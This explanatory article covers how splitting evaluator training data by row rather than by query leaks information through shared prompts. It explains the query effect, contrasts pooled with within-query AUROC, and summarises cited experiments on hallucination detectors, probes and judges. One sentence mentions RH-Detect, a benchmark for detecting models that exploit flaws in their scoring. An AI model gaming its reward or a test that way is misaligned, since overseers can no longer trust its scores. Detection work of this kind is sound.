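# Splitting evaluation data for generated text by query, and how shared prompts and topics cause leakage

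## What is a query-level split?

A query-level split divides a dataset into training and test sets so that all records sharing a prompt go to the same set. It matters most for datasets of machine-written text, which usually hold several answers to each prompt. If a researcher randomly splits such a dataset by record, many prompts end up in both sets, and the test no longer measures how well a trained model handles prompts it hasn't seen in training.

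A *query* is the prompt or question, and a *response* is one text generated for it. A *row* is one labelled record in the dataset, containing a query and either one response or two responses to compare. A *row-level split* assigns each row to training or test at random, regardless of its query.

### How the data arise

People who build these datasets start from a list of queries, collect several responses to each, and then label them. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one, which gave 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored all four responses to an instruction in a single pass, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

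The responses to a query can come from one model or several. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) sampled ten responses to each question from one model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) put harmful and borderline questions to 16 models and also varied the style of attack and the randomness of the output. Its 9,968 prompts produced 563,216 rows, an average of about 56 per prompt, but prompts from the main sources have about 99 rows each and those from the supplementary sources have fewer than six.

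Human labelling also produces datasets with several rows per prompt. The smaller version of *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of safety-labelled answers, has 30,207 question–answer pairs but only 7,774 distinct prompts, and about three quarters of those prompts have exactly three responses. The larger version has 333,963 annotated pairs on 16,851 prompts. Only 99,734 of those pairs are distinct, so each distinct pair appears more than three times on average.

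Some datasets label each response with a verdict (safe or unsafe, correct or hallucinated) or a numerical score, while others record preferences between responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual preference row as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) of a prompt, the response an annotator preferred, and the one the annotator rejected. When annotators rank K responses to the same prompt, the ranking yields K(K − 1)/2 such pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, ranked four to nine responses per prompt. One prompt could therefore supply 6 to 36 comparisons.

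### What developers train on them

Developers use these rows to train an *evaluator*, meaning any model that scores or labels generated text. A reward model is the best-known kind. It assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y given a prompt x, and training adjusts it so that preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the model's probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ is

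σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers then use the reward model's scores to steer the training of a language model.

A safety judge labels responses as harmful or harmless. Jeon and colleagues trained one on the majority vote of seven existing judges, hoping to make it cheaper to run. A hallucination detector flags responses that are factually wrong. Sharma and colleagues built one that uses the internal states of the language model that wrote the response. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses them to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. BLEURT, a learned quality metric, scores a text by comparing it with a reference answer. Sharma and colleagues used BLEURT and a measure of word overlap to decide which responses counted as hallucinated,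 so the output of one evaluator became part of the training label for another.

People test an evaluator on held-out data to estimate how well it will do on new material. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on its training data and fail on anything new. Holding out a random portion of the data solves this problem when the samples are independent. The guide warns that this assumption fails when the data contain groups of dependent samples, such as several medical samples from each patient. To test whether a model works on new patients, every sample in the test set must come from a patient who is absent from the training set.

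For evaluators, the query plays the role of the patient. A reward model in use will score responses to prompts written after its training data were collected, and a safety judge will receive questions its developers did not think of. The held-out score is normally meant to estimate performance on such new queries.

### Leakage

*Leakage* is information that reaches a model in training and makes its test score a wrong estimate of performance on the cases the test should represent. This definition follows *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), which describes leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. The relationship doesn't exist in the population the researchers want to make claims about, so it usually inflates the score. Kapoor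 and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers in total, and regard that count as a lower bound.

They sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

| Heading | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data are not cleanly separated | No test set at all; pre-processing on both parts together; feature selection on both parts together; duplicates across the two parts |
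| The model uses features it should not have | One type, such as predicting hypertension from the use of drugs for hypertension |
| The test set does not come from the population of interest | Test data older than the training data; dependence between training and test samples; biased sampling of the test set |

When the same query appears on both sides of a split, the training and test samples are dependent. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this dependence with a study of tissue images in which the training and test data came from the same patients. The study's claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but the test used patients who were also in the training data.

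Shared queries are easy to confuse with duplicates, but a search for repeated rows won't find them, because two responses to one query are different texts, often with different labels. A careless split of the larger *BeaverTails* release could put two annotations of the same prompt-response pair on opposite sides. Removing the repeated pairs would still leave about six distinct responses per prompt, which could also end up on both sides of the split.

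Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between the training and test data as leakage unless the claim itself concerns data with the same dependence. For example, an evaluator that will only ever score fresh responses to a fixed list of prompts may properly be tested on those prompts. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, go further and argue that identifying leakage requires knowing the task and the learning set-up, not just the overlap. They also argue that a biased test sample is not leakage, because it distorts the evaluation without passing any knowledge from test data into training. A shared query seems to count as leakage even under this narrower definition, because the training rows carry information about the prompts in the test.

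### The two splits side by side

Take three queries, A, B and C, with four responses each. Both divisions below put eight rows in training and four in test.

| Query | By row: training | By row: test | By query: training | By query: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2, A4 | A3 | A1, A2, A3, A4 | none |
| B | B2, B3 | B1, B4 | none | B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| C | C1, C3, C4 | C2 | C1, C2, C3, C4 | none |

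With the row-level split, the evaluator has trained on at least two other responses to every query in the test set, whereas with the query-level split it has seen nothing from B. The two splits have the same sizes, so, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a reader can hardly tell from aggregate results which one a paper used.

The two procedures have several names. Sharma and colleagues call them question-level and answer-level splits. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, calls the first kind prompt-grouped and applies it to three safety datasets, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same training, validation or test part. The scikit-learn guide uses the general term group-wise cross-validation. Jeon and colleagues call the second kind a row-level split, as does Chakravorty (2026) in *Small Is Enough*, where the examples share a target paragraph rather than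 a prompt. Chakravorty had three models paraphrase each of 487 paragraphs by one scientist, then trained a rewriter to restore the originals. A random split of the 1,461 resulting pairs would have put the same target paragraph in both parts, so Chakravorty split the data by paragraph, with 414 paragraphs for training and 73 for evaluation.

This leakage is well known but still occurs. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models that exploit flaws in their scoring, draws on several sources that use the same prompt for both cheating and clean responses, and it keeps identical prompts from appearing in both training and evaluation data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that randomly splitting related rows inflated results in its earlier versions. Sharma and colleagues found that the released code of a competing detector splits the data by answer rather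 than by question, which raised scores for every trained detector they compared.

### How often a row-level split divides a query

Suppose a query has K rows, one for each response, and each row goes to training with probability p, independently of the others. The query stays whole in only two ways. All K rows land in training, with probability p^K, or all K land in test, with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case the query is on both sides, so

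P(query divided) = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

If each query has two responses and each response is assigned at random with an 80% chance of going to training, the probability that a query has responses in both training and test is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, or about a third. This setup is realistic because PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets in Kadadekar's study, stores two responses in each of its 82,118 records, and anyone who wants to classify responses individually has to break up the records.

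With ten responses per question and a 75% training share, the formula gives 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944. Sharma and colleagues used this set-up and compared the formula with their actual splits. Between 92.6% and 95.7% of the eligible questions fell on both sides, across two models, two datasets and five random runs.

The formula counts queries, which understates the trouble, because a test score is an average over test rows. Take a row that has landed in the test part. Its query is new to the evaluator only if the other K − 1 rows landed there too, so the chance that the evaluator has already trained on the query is

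P(query seen in training | row in test) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K−1).

For two responses and p = 0.8, 80% of test rows have a query that also appears in training, although only 32% of queries are divided. The first figure is higher because most undivided queries are entirely in training and contribute no test rows. With four responses per query, as in *UltraFeedback*, the share rises to 99.2%. With ten responses and p = 0.75, fewer than one test row in 100,000 would belong to an unseen query. A row-level test set with about four or more responses per query therefore contains almost no new queries, and its score provides almost no direct evidence of performance on them.

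Queries in real datasets have different numbers of responses, so the calculation applies separately to each group of queries with the same number. In the smaller *BeaverTails* release, an 80% training share would divide 48% of the prompts with three responses, and 74% of those with six, between training and test. In a preference dataset, K is the number of comparisons, so a prompt with four ranked responses has K = 6. The formula assumes that each row is assigned independently, which is slightly inaccurate when software fixes the exact size of the test set, but the error is noticeable only in tiny datasets. For the twelve rows in the table above, the formula gives 79% and an exact count gives 86%.

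A query-level split reduces both probabilities to zero for prompts with identical text. Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can still end up on opposite sides of the split.

### Other uses of the same words

Leakage through the split is separate from the presence of benchmark text in a language model's pre-training data, the large body of text the model was first trained on. A researcher can divide the labelled rows without any leakage between them and still build the evaluator on a language model whose pre-training data included the test questions.

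"Query split" also has an older meaning in research on turning English questions into SQL, the command language of databases. There, the query is the SQL command. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the names and numbers in each command with variables, then splitting the data so that no resulting command appears on both sides. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) refines this method under the name "template split".

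## How can a shared query raise a score without better judgement?

Under a row-level split, an evaluator has usually trained on other responses to the queries in its test set. This can raise its score because responses to the same query tend to share a label. For example, most answers to a very hard question are wrong, and almost any answer to a harmless question is safe. An evaluator that has learned which label a query's responses usually get can predict the label of a new response without using the response's text.

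### The query effect

Let y be 1 if a response is bad (wrong, say, or harmful) and 0 if it is good. For a query q, let p_q be its base rate, the share of its responses that are bad. The label of response k to query q is then

y_qk = p_q + e_qk.

The base rate p_q is the *query effect*, the part of a label that is predictable just from which query the response answers. The remainder, e_qk, is the *response effect*. Anyone who recognises the query and knows its history can predict p_q, but predicting e_qk requires examining the response.

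The variance of the labels divides in the same way:

Var(y) = Var(p_q) + the average of p_q(1 − p_q).

If all queries have the same base rate, Var(p_q) is zero and recognising a query does not help predict the label. If each query's responses all have the same label, p_q(1 − p_q) is zero and the query fully determines the label. Real data lie between these extremes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that attempted the same tasks several times, so a task corresponds to a query and an attempt to a response. Across 6,834 attempts by 17 models, about 70% of the variance in outcomes was between combinations of model and task, and the rest was between one model's attempts at the same task.

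A row-level split gives the evaluator access to p_q. The evaluator is trained on several labelled responses to query q, and its input includes the query's text or something else that identifies the query. It can therefore reduce its training error by associating that feature with the usual label for q. It then gives the same label to other responses to q in the test set, because they share the feature.

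Deleting the prompt from the input wouldn't reliably prevent this, because answers often repeat the names and subject of the question. Probes have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model computes its internal state at each response token from the prompt as well as the preceding tokens, so those states carry information about the prompt. Jeon and colleagues kept all rows with the same question in the same split for this reason. They argued that their safety judge would otherwise be memorising instead of detecting harmful responses.

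### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 queries with ten responses each. For half the queries, nine of the ten responses are bad, and for the other half, only one is. Neither the responses nor the wording of the queries reveals the label, so no evaluator can do better than chance on a query it hasn't seen.

Suppose an evaluator can't judge responses and only stores the majority label of each query in its training data. Under a row-level split, it repeats that label for the held-out responses and is right about 90% of the time. Under a query-level split, it has no stored label for any test query and is right 50% of the time.

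An evaluator can score well by copying labels from just a few training responses to the same query. Suppose each response is bad with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the query, and independently of the other responses to it. Copying the label of one training response then gives an accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Taking the majority label of three gives 87.8%, and of seven, 89.8%. Leakage can therefore raise the score even when a dataset has only two responses per query. If 80% of the responses are used for training, about four in five test responses have the other response to their query in the training set. An evaluator that copies those labels and guesses on the rest would score 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 76%.

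The gain depends on how far the base rates are from one half. With perfect memory, accuracy is the average, across queries, of the larger of p_q and 1 − p_q. Base rates of 60% and 40% would give only 60% accuracy, and if every query had a base rate of 50%, memory would not help.

Memory can also displace judgement. Suppose the responses in the example contain a clue that points to the correct label 80% of the time. On new queries, the most accurate policy is to follow the clue, which gives 80% accuracy. On remembered queries, the base rate is stronger evidence than the clue, so the most accurate policy is to ignore the clue, which gives 90%. A developer who compared two evaluators by their accuracy on a row-level split could therefore choose the one that doesn't use the response.

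### Pooled and within-query AUROC

Accuracy doesn't show whether an evaluator is separating queries or responses. Two versions of AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank bad responses above good ones, make the difference visible. *Pooled AUROC* is the chance that a random bad response gets a higher badness score than a random good one, with responses drawn from all queries together. A tie counts as half, so an uninformative score gets 50%. *Within-query AUROC* makes the same comparison only between responses to the same query. Sharma and colleagues define it as

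(1/N) Σ_q Σ_k Σ_k′ [1(s_qk > s_qk′) + ½·1(s_qk = s_qk′)],

where s is the score, k runs over the bad responses to query q, k′ runs over the good ones, and N is the total number of such pairs. Queries whose responses are all good or all bad contribute nothing.

An evaluator that gives every response to a query the same score produces only ties within queries. Each tie counts as half, so its within-query AUROC is exactly 50%, however high its pooled AUROC is.

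In the worked example, the evaluator with perfect memory gives every response to a query the same score, either 0.9 or 0.1. Of all pairs of one good and one bad response, it orders 81% correctly, ties 18% and gets 1% wrong. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUROC is 81% + 9% = 90%, while its within-query AUROC is 50%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-question version of this example. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found one in real data, where a coding agent solved one task nine times out of ten and another once out of ten.

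Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the exact relation between the measures:

pooled = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between.

Here "between" is the AUROC over pairs from different queries, and λ is the share of bad–good pairs that come from the same query. This share is usually tiny. In the worked example, with 500 bad and 500 good responses, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs share a query, so λ is 0.36%. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, λ was never above 0.07%. Almost all the comparisons in a pooled AUROC are therefore between responses to different queries. Good judgement of responses helps with these comparisons, but so does knowledge of the queries, and the pooled AUROC can't separate the two effects.

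Bulut also measured how well a query's other labels predict whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without looking at the problem or the solution. The pooled AUROC was 87.3%, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, it was 91.7%. A row-level split puts most of those other attempts, with their labels, into the training data.

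This kind of score can mislead anyone who computes its within-query AUROC. Leaving a correct response out of its own query's average lowers the average, and leaving out an incorrect one raises it. The score therefore ranks every incorrect response above every correct one to the same query, so its within-query AUROC is 0%, as Bulut notes. An evaluator that memorises base rates would show the same artefact if a researcher tested it by holding out one row at a time. With a single fixed split, the evaluator gives all held-out responses to a query the same score, so its within-query AUROC is 50%.

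### Predicting the difficulty of a new query

A query-level split prevents an evaluator from memorizing test queries, but it doesn't remove the query effect, because the wording of a new query can also reveal its likely base rate. In the worked example, we assumed that wording gives no such clue, but real questions often look hard or easy.

Some probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct before any of it has been written, so they can't be judging the answer itself. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes to do this using a language model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. The probes did less well on questions requiring mathematical reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success from activations before generation. For one model set to reason at length,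 GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 64% and a small neural network reached 76%.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested such predictions under a query-level split. They used 67,074 attempts by one model at 6,306 programming tasks and kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the split. Their predictors read the first two to twenty turns of an attempt and estimated whether it would fail. Pooled AUROC was between 66.0% and 67.2%, which suggests modest skill, but AUROC within tasks was between 49.4% and 50.1%, which is about chance. A predictor that saw only the task description and the name of the software project had a pooled AUROC of 61.6%.

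The same pattern appears in scores that involve no training, where leakage through a split is impossible. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of a language model's certainty, computed from its next-token probabilities. Across five models, every measure was better at identifying the questions a model usually answers correctly than at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question. For one of the models, all four measures were close to chance at separating responses to the same question.

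Bulut re-examined a published result in which a probe on the first four tokens of a reasoning trace predicted the final outcome. The reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 84.9%, close to the published 84%. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 49.6% (95% interval 46.6% to 52.7%). The two figures come from different subsets of the data, but those 22 problems contained 94% of all the failures. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training, a new probe reached 55.6% within problems after 32 tokens, so the activations did contain some information about individual attempts. The original probe had picked up the much larger differences between problems.

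Predicting a query's difficulty is a real ability that carries over to new queries, so it isn't leakage, and it helps with some decisions. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes for the final answer. Average accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%, while generated tokens fell by 82.4%. But knowing a query's difficulty can't help choose among responses to it, because it raises or lowers all their scores equally. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping unpromising attempts early improved results only once within-task AUROC reached roughly 84–93%. The early monitors they tested were at 50–55%.

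Reward models trained on pairs are a partial exception. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), so any amount that depends only on the prompt x, such as a query's general difficulty, cancels out. But these models can rely too little on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in a reward model's training data with other prompts from the same data. The differences between the two responses' rewards stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the model was largely ignoring the prompt.

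### Three hallucination detectors

Sharma and colleagues report pooled and within-query AUROC for their own detector, LOTUS, and for two earlier ones, HARP and ACT-ViT. All three use a language model's internal states, and all the figures below come from a query-level split. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and TyDiQA-GP has 440 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Each cell gives the pooled figure first, then the within-query figure, in per cent.

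| Language model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.5 / 67.8 | 85.4 / 78.5 | 87.8 / 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 79.9 / 82.7 | 82.8 / 81.9 | 87.9 / 88.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 79.6 / 67.8 | 89.1 / 83.5 | 89.2 / 82.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 75.0 / 75.9 | 79.4 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 81.3 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector scores lower within queries than on pooled data. HARP drops the most, by about 10 points with Qwen and 12 with LLaMA. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more of HARP's pooled score comes from differences between questions. The LLaMA figure is uncertain because HARP's within-query AUROC with that model has a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs. Scores on TyDiQA-GP do not drop consistently.

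The make-up of the test set may explain part of the loss on TruthfulQA. Sharma and colleagues trained the detectors only on questions that the language model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, but they added all the other questions to the test set. A detector can raise its pooled score by spotting these added questions, which the model can't answer. They never enter the within-query score, because every response to them counts as a hallucination.

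Even HARP's lowest within-query figure is well above 50%, so these detectors distinguish between responses to the same question, unlike the early failure monitors and the probe that Bulut reconstructed. The query effect can account for nearly all of a pooled score or for little of it, and the only way to find out is to measure it on the data in question.

By Bulut's formula, the difference between the two AUROCs equals (1 − λ) × (between − within). It therefore shows how much better an evaluator does across queries than within them, and it can be negative, as it is for HARP on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a study of methods for predicting whether generated programs are correct, describes the difference as the part of the pooled score that comes from ranking programming problems. But a difference of zero doesn't prove that the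 evaluator ignores the query.

### Measuring what the question alone gives away

Within-query AUROC requires several responses per query, some good and some bad. Many datasets have only one response per query, so λ is zero and the pooled score consists entirely of comparisons between queries. The alternative for these datasets is to measure how well a predictor does from the query alone.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built such a measure in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They studied predictors that read a language model's internal state just before it answers and estimate whether the answer will be correct. These predictors can use shortcuts in the question, such as its format. LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions in the Mintaka dataset and 55% of those that ask for a named entity. Incomplete answer keys can create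 another shortcut. In the ParaRel dataset, "physics" is the only accepted answer to a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, so the correct answer "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. A predictor can then learn that questions about someone's field of work tend to be labelled "wrong".

Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the score of a classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether the large model, LLaMA-3-8B, answered correctly. Sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a vector, which is the classifier's only input. The classifier receives no information from inside the large model, and the encoder is too small to store many of the answers, so the classifier's success should reflect general properties of the question. Subtracting the AQE from the score of a probe on the large model's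 internal states gives an estimate of what the probe gains from information about the model.

The AQE, measured as an AUROC, ranged from 66.7% to 82.6% across six datasets. It was highest on ParaRel, where the probe reached 88.8%, so the question alone accounted for 32.6 of the 38.8 points by which the probe beat chance. When Seo and colleagues tested on subject domains that were absent from training, ParaRel's AQE fell to 57.6%, which suggests that much of it came from base rates that differ by domain. The probe fell to 70.3%, so the gap between the two grew from 6.2 to 12.8 points.

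The AQE is good evidence that questions alone predict many of these labels, but the subtraction is less reliable because the contributions of question and model to AUROC don't simply add up. With an AQE of 82.6%, even a perfect probe could gain only 17.4 points, so the growth from 6.2 to 12.8 points may partly reflect the extra room for improvement. On Explain, a dataset of requests for long explanations, the difference instead shrank from 15.3 to 6.7 points on new domains.

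Seo and colleagues studied whether a language model's internal states show that it knows an answer, not whether an evaluator can judge a response. Their predictors run before the model generates an answer, so they would give the same score to every response sampled for a question. Everything the researchers measure, including the part they attribute to the model's own knowledge, is therefore part of the query effect.

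### Labels inherited from the prompt

In the extreme case, someone labels only the prompt and copies that label to every response, so the response effect is zero. Jeon and colleagues used a held-out set of this kind for their safety judges. They took 1,400 prompts from two public safety benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, and generated responses to each in 32 configurations of model, prompting style and sampling temperature. Removing failed runs left 42,899 responses. Each one has the label that the benchmark gave its prompt, and nobody labelled the responses themselves.

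With such labels, every prompt's base rate is 0 or 1. A classifier that reads only the prompt can get a perfect score, while one that recognises a refusal of a harmful request as safe is marked wrong. Within-query AUROC can't be computed, because no prompt has responses with different labels. The set also contains far less information than you would expect from its size, since about 31 rows share each of the 1,400 labels. If a researcher split it by row, a classifier that remembered the label of one response could correctly label every other response to the same prompt.

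Jeon and colleagues avoided that error by keeping both benchmarks out of training, so shared queries didn't inflate their results. But their classifiers learned from seven judges' votes on individual responses, while the test compared the classifiers' verdicts with labels for prompts. The paper describes the test labels as human-adjudicated, but any human adjudication was of the prompts, not the 42,899 responses the classifiers had to judge.

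## How much do scores change when the split changes?

The share of test rows whose query also appears in training doesn't measure how much this overlap affects test scores. An evaluator may make little use of the query, or the query may reveal little about the label. To measure the effect, a researcher has to train the same evaluator on the same dataset under each split and compare the test scores.

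### Three hallucination detectors under both splits

Sharma and colleagues ran this experiment with the three hallucination detectors described earlier, their own LOTUS and its rivals HARP and ACT-ViT. Besides TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, they used two larger datasets, NQ-Open (3,610 questions) and TriviaQA (9,960), again with ten responses per question from both Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. As before, only questions the model had answered correctly at least once were eligible for training. They assigned 75% of this eligible data to training, splitting it either by question or by individual response. They kept the responses, labels, features and training procedure the same, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

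The detectors process a model's internal states differently. HARP reduces the last layer's state at each token to 256 numbers, scores each token with a small neural network, and uses the highest score as the score of the response. ACT-ViT shrinks the states to a grid of 8 layers by 20 token positions and feeds the grid to a small transformer. LOTUS summarises each response in 896 numbers and classifies it with a random forest of 200 decision trees.

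Each cell gives the pooled AUROC as a percentage under the row-level split, then under the query-level split, with the drop in brackets. The drops come from the unrounded scores.

| Language model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 81.0 / 67.7 (13.3) | 82.9 / 79.1 (3.8) | 91.1 / 79.3 (11.9) |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 85.2 / 77.5 (7.6) | 87.6 / 85.4 (2.2) | 94.0 / 87.8 (6.2) |
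| Qwen, TriviaQA | 92.5 / 88.8 (3.8) | 93.6 / 92.8 (0.8) | 94.1 / 91.7 (2.4) |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 91.8 / 79.9 (11.9) | 86.8 / 82.8 (4.0) | 94.7 / 87.9 (6.9) |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 86.6 / 80.6 (6.0) | 87.4 / 83.0 (4.4) | 92.0 / 85.4 (6.6) |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 84.8 / 79.6 (5.3) | 90.7 / 89.1 (1.6) | 94.4 / 89.2 (5.2) |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 88.1 / 82.5 (5.5) | 89.7 / 87.8 (1.9) | 89.5 / 84.7 (4.8) |
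| LLaMA, TyDiQA-GP | 85.7 / 75.0 (10.7) | 84.7 / 79.4 (5.3) | 90.1 / 82.5 (7.6) |

Every detector scored lower in every setting when its test questions were new. The average drop was 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT. The largest drop was HARP's, from 81.0 to 67.7 on NQ-Open with Qwen, which removed more than two fifths of its margin over chance.

Scores also tended to vary less between runs under the row-level split. On NQ-Open with Qwen, the standard deviation of LOTUS's score over the five runs was 1.0 point under the row-level split and 5.2 points under the query-level split. Only 360 of the 3,610 questions were eligible in that setting, so the about 280 correct responses in the query-level test set all came from about 90 questions.

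Besides memory of the test questions, differences in the amount of training data could explain part of the drop. A row-level split trains the detector on nearly all the eligible questions, while a query-level split uses three quarters of them, and more varied training data could raise scores by itself. Another result in the same paper suggests that this effect is small. On TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, doubling the number of training questions from half to all of those available raised LOTUS's query-level score by 1.5 to 2.6 points. The one-third increase from a query-level to a row-level split would then add about a point, while the drops in those four settings are 5.2 to 7.6 points.

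The ineligible questions probably enlarge the drops too, because all the responses to them are in the test set and count as hallucinations. With Qwen on NQ-Open, they make up about 97% of the test rows, so under the row-level split nearly all correct test responses answer questions from training, and nearly all hallucinated ones answer new questions. A score that recorded only whether a question had appeared in training would reach an AUROC of about 99%. The detectors could not learn this rule directly, because they were trained only on eligible questions, but anything that made them more confident about familiar questions would have raised their scores. A dataset without this imbalance might show less inflation.

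### When the split changes the ranking

Differences of this size can change which detector looks best. On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, HARP scores 91.8 under the row-level split but 79.9 under the query-level split, where LOTUS scores 87.9. Comparing HARP's row-level score with LOTUS's query-level score would make HARP look better, although LOTUS scores higher when both use the query-level split.

A reader could easily make this mistake with published results. HARP's released code splits the data by response, and HARP's published scores with Qwen are 84.0 on NQ-Open, 88.1 on TruthfulQA, 92.8 on TriviaQA and 88.4 on TyDiQA-GP. All four of these scores, and three of the four published with LLaMA, are higher than LOTUS's query-level scores. Yet LOTUS scored higher in all eight comparisons when Sharma and colleagues ran both detectors under the query-level split. The published scores come from a different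 set of generated responses, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a single run of HARP's code on the new Qwen responses came within 3.5 points of each published score. With LLaMA, the reruns scored 1 to 5 points below the published results, and the researchers could not identify why.

Some detectors gain more from a row-level split than others, so using the same row-level split for every detector doesn't solve the problem. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP beats ACT-ViT by 4.9 points with Qwen and 0.9 with LLaMA under the row-level split, but loses by 2.9 and 4.4 points, respectively, under the query-level split.

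Sharma and colleagues have a stake in these comparisons because they are testing their own method, LOTUS, against rivals. But they don't seem to have chosen the split to favor it. LOTUS beats HARP in all eight settings under either split, and it does worse against ACT-ViT, the stronger rival, under the query-level split. With Qwen, its lead over ACT-ViT shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.2 on NQ-Open, and a lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 1.1 on TriviaQA.

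### A case where the split made no difference

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found almost no difference between the two kinds of split. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, which correspond to queries here. Each problem had a clean version and one to three corrupted versions with a wrong intermediate result planted in the working, for 1,400 versions in total. A linear probe on a language model's activations classified each version as clean or corrupted.

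Across five model set-ups, the probe's AUROC was 99.1% to 99.7% with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 99.2% to 99.8% when all versions of a problem were kept in one fold. No set-up changed by more than 0.3 points, and most scores were slightly higher with grouping.

One explanation is that each problem has both clean and corrupted versions, so recognising the problem reveals little about the label. The dataset's design supports this, because a half, two thirds or three quarters of a problem's versions are corrupted, depending on the number of steps. Only about 5% of the variance in the labels is therefore between problems, compared with about 70% between model–task combinations in the agent data described earlier. Scoring each version by its problem's exact share of corrupted versions would give an AUROC of only 63%, and this would work just as well on new problems, since the share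 can be worked out from the number of steps. In the probe experiment itself, Goel and colleagues describe one clean and two corrupted conditions per problem, so every problem has a base rate of two thirds and remembering it doesn't help predict the label.

But the lowest grouped score was 99.2%, so leakage could have added at most 0.8 points to it. The experiment would have shown almost no difference even if problems had differed greatly in their base rates. It is good evidence that this probe's high score doesn't depend on repeated problems, but it can't show how much balanced labels protect a weaker evaluator. It also doesn't remove all similarity between training and test data, because the 500 problems come from just 12 templates.

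### Judges that have seen the question

An experiment on trained judges shows that balanced labels don't rule out inflated scores. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to pick the correct one of two responses to a question. Every pair had one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the responses shown in both orders. Knowing the question therefore gave no direct clue to the verdict.

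They trained judges from three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, with three common training methods. Each training set held either 70,000 comparisons on competition-style mathematics problems or 10,000 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They trained each judge once and gave it two tests of 2,500 comparisons each. One test used new responses to questions from the training set, and the other used questions that were not in it. The same language models wrote the responses for both tests.

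Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen questions, and Singh and colleagues describe the drops as large. Scores dropped the most for Mistral-24B, the biggest judge, under every training method. They usually dropped the least for judges trained only to imitate correct verdicts.

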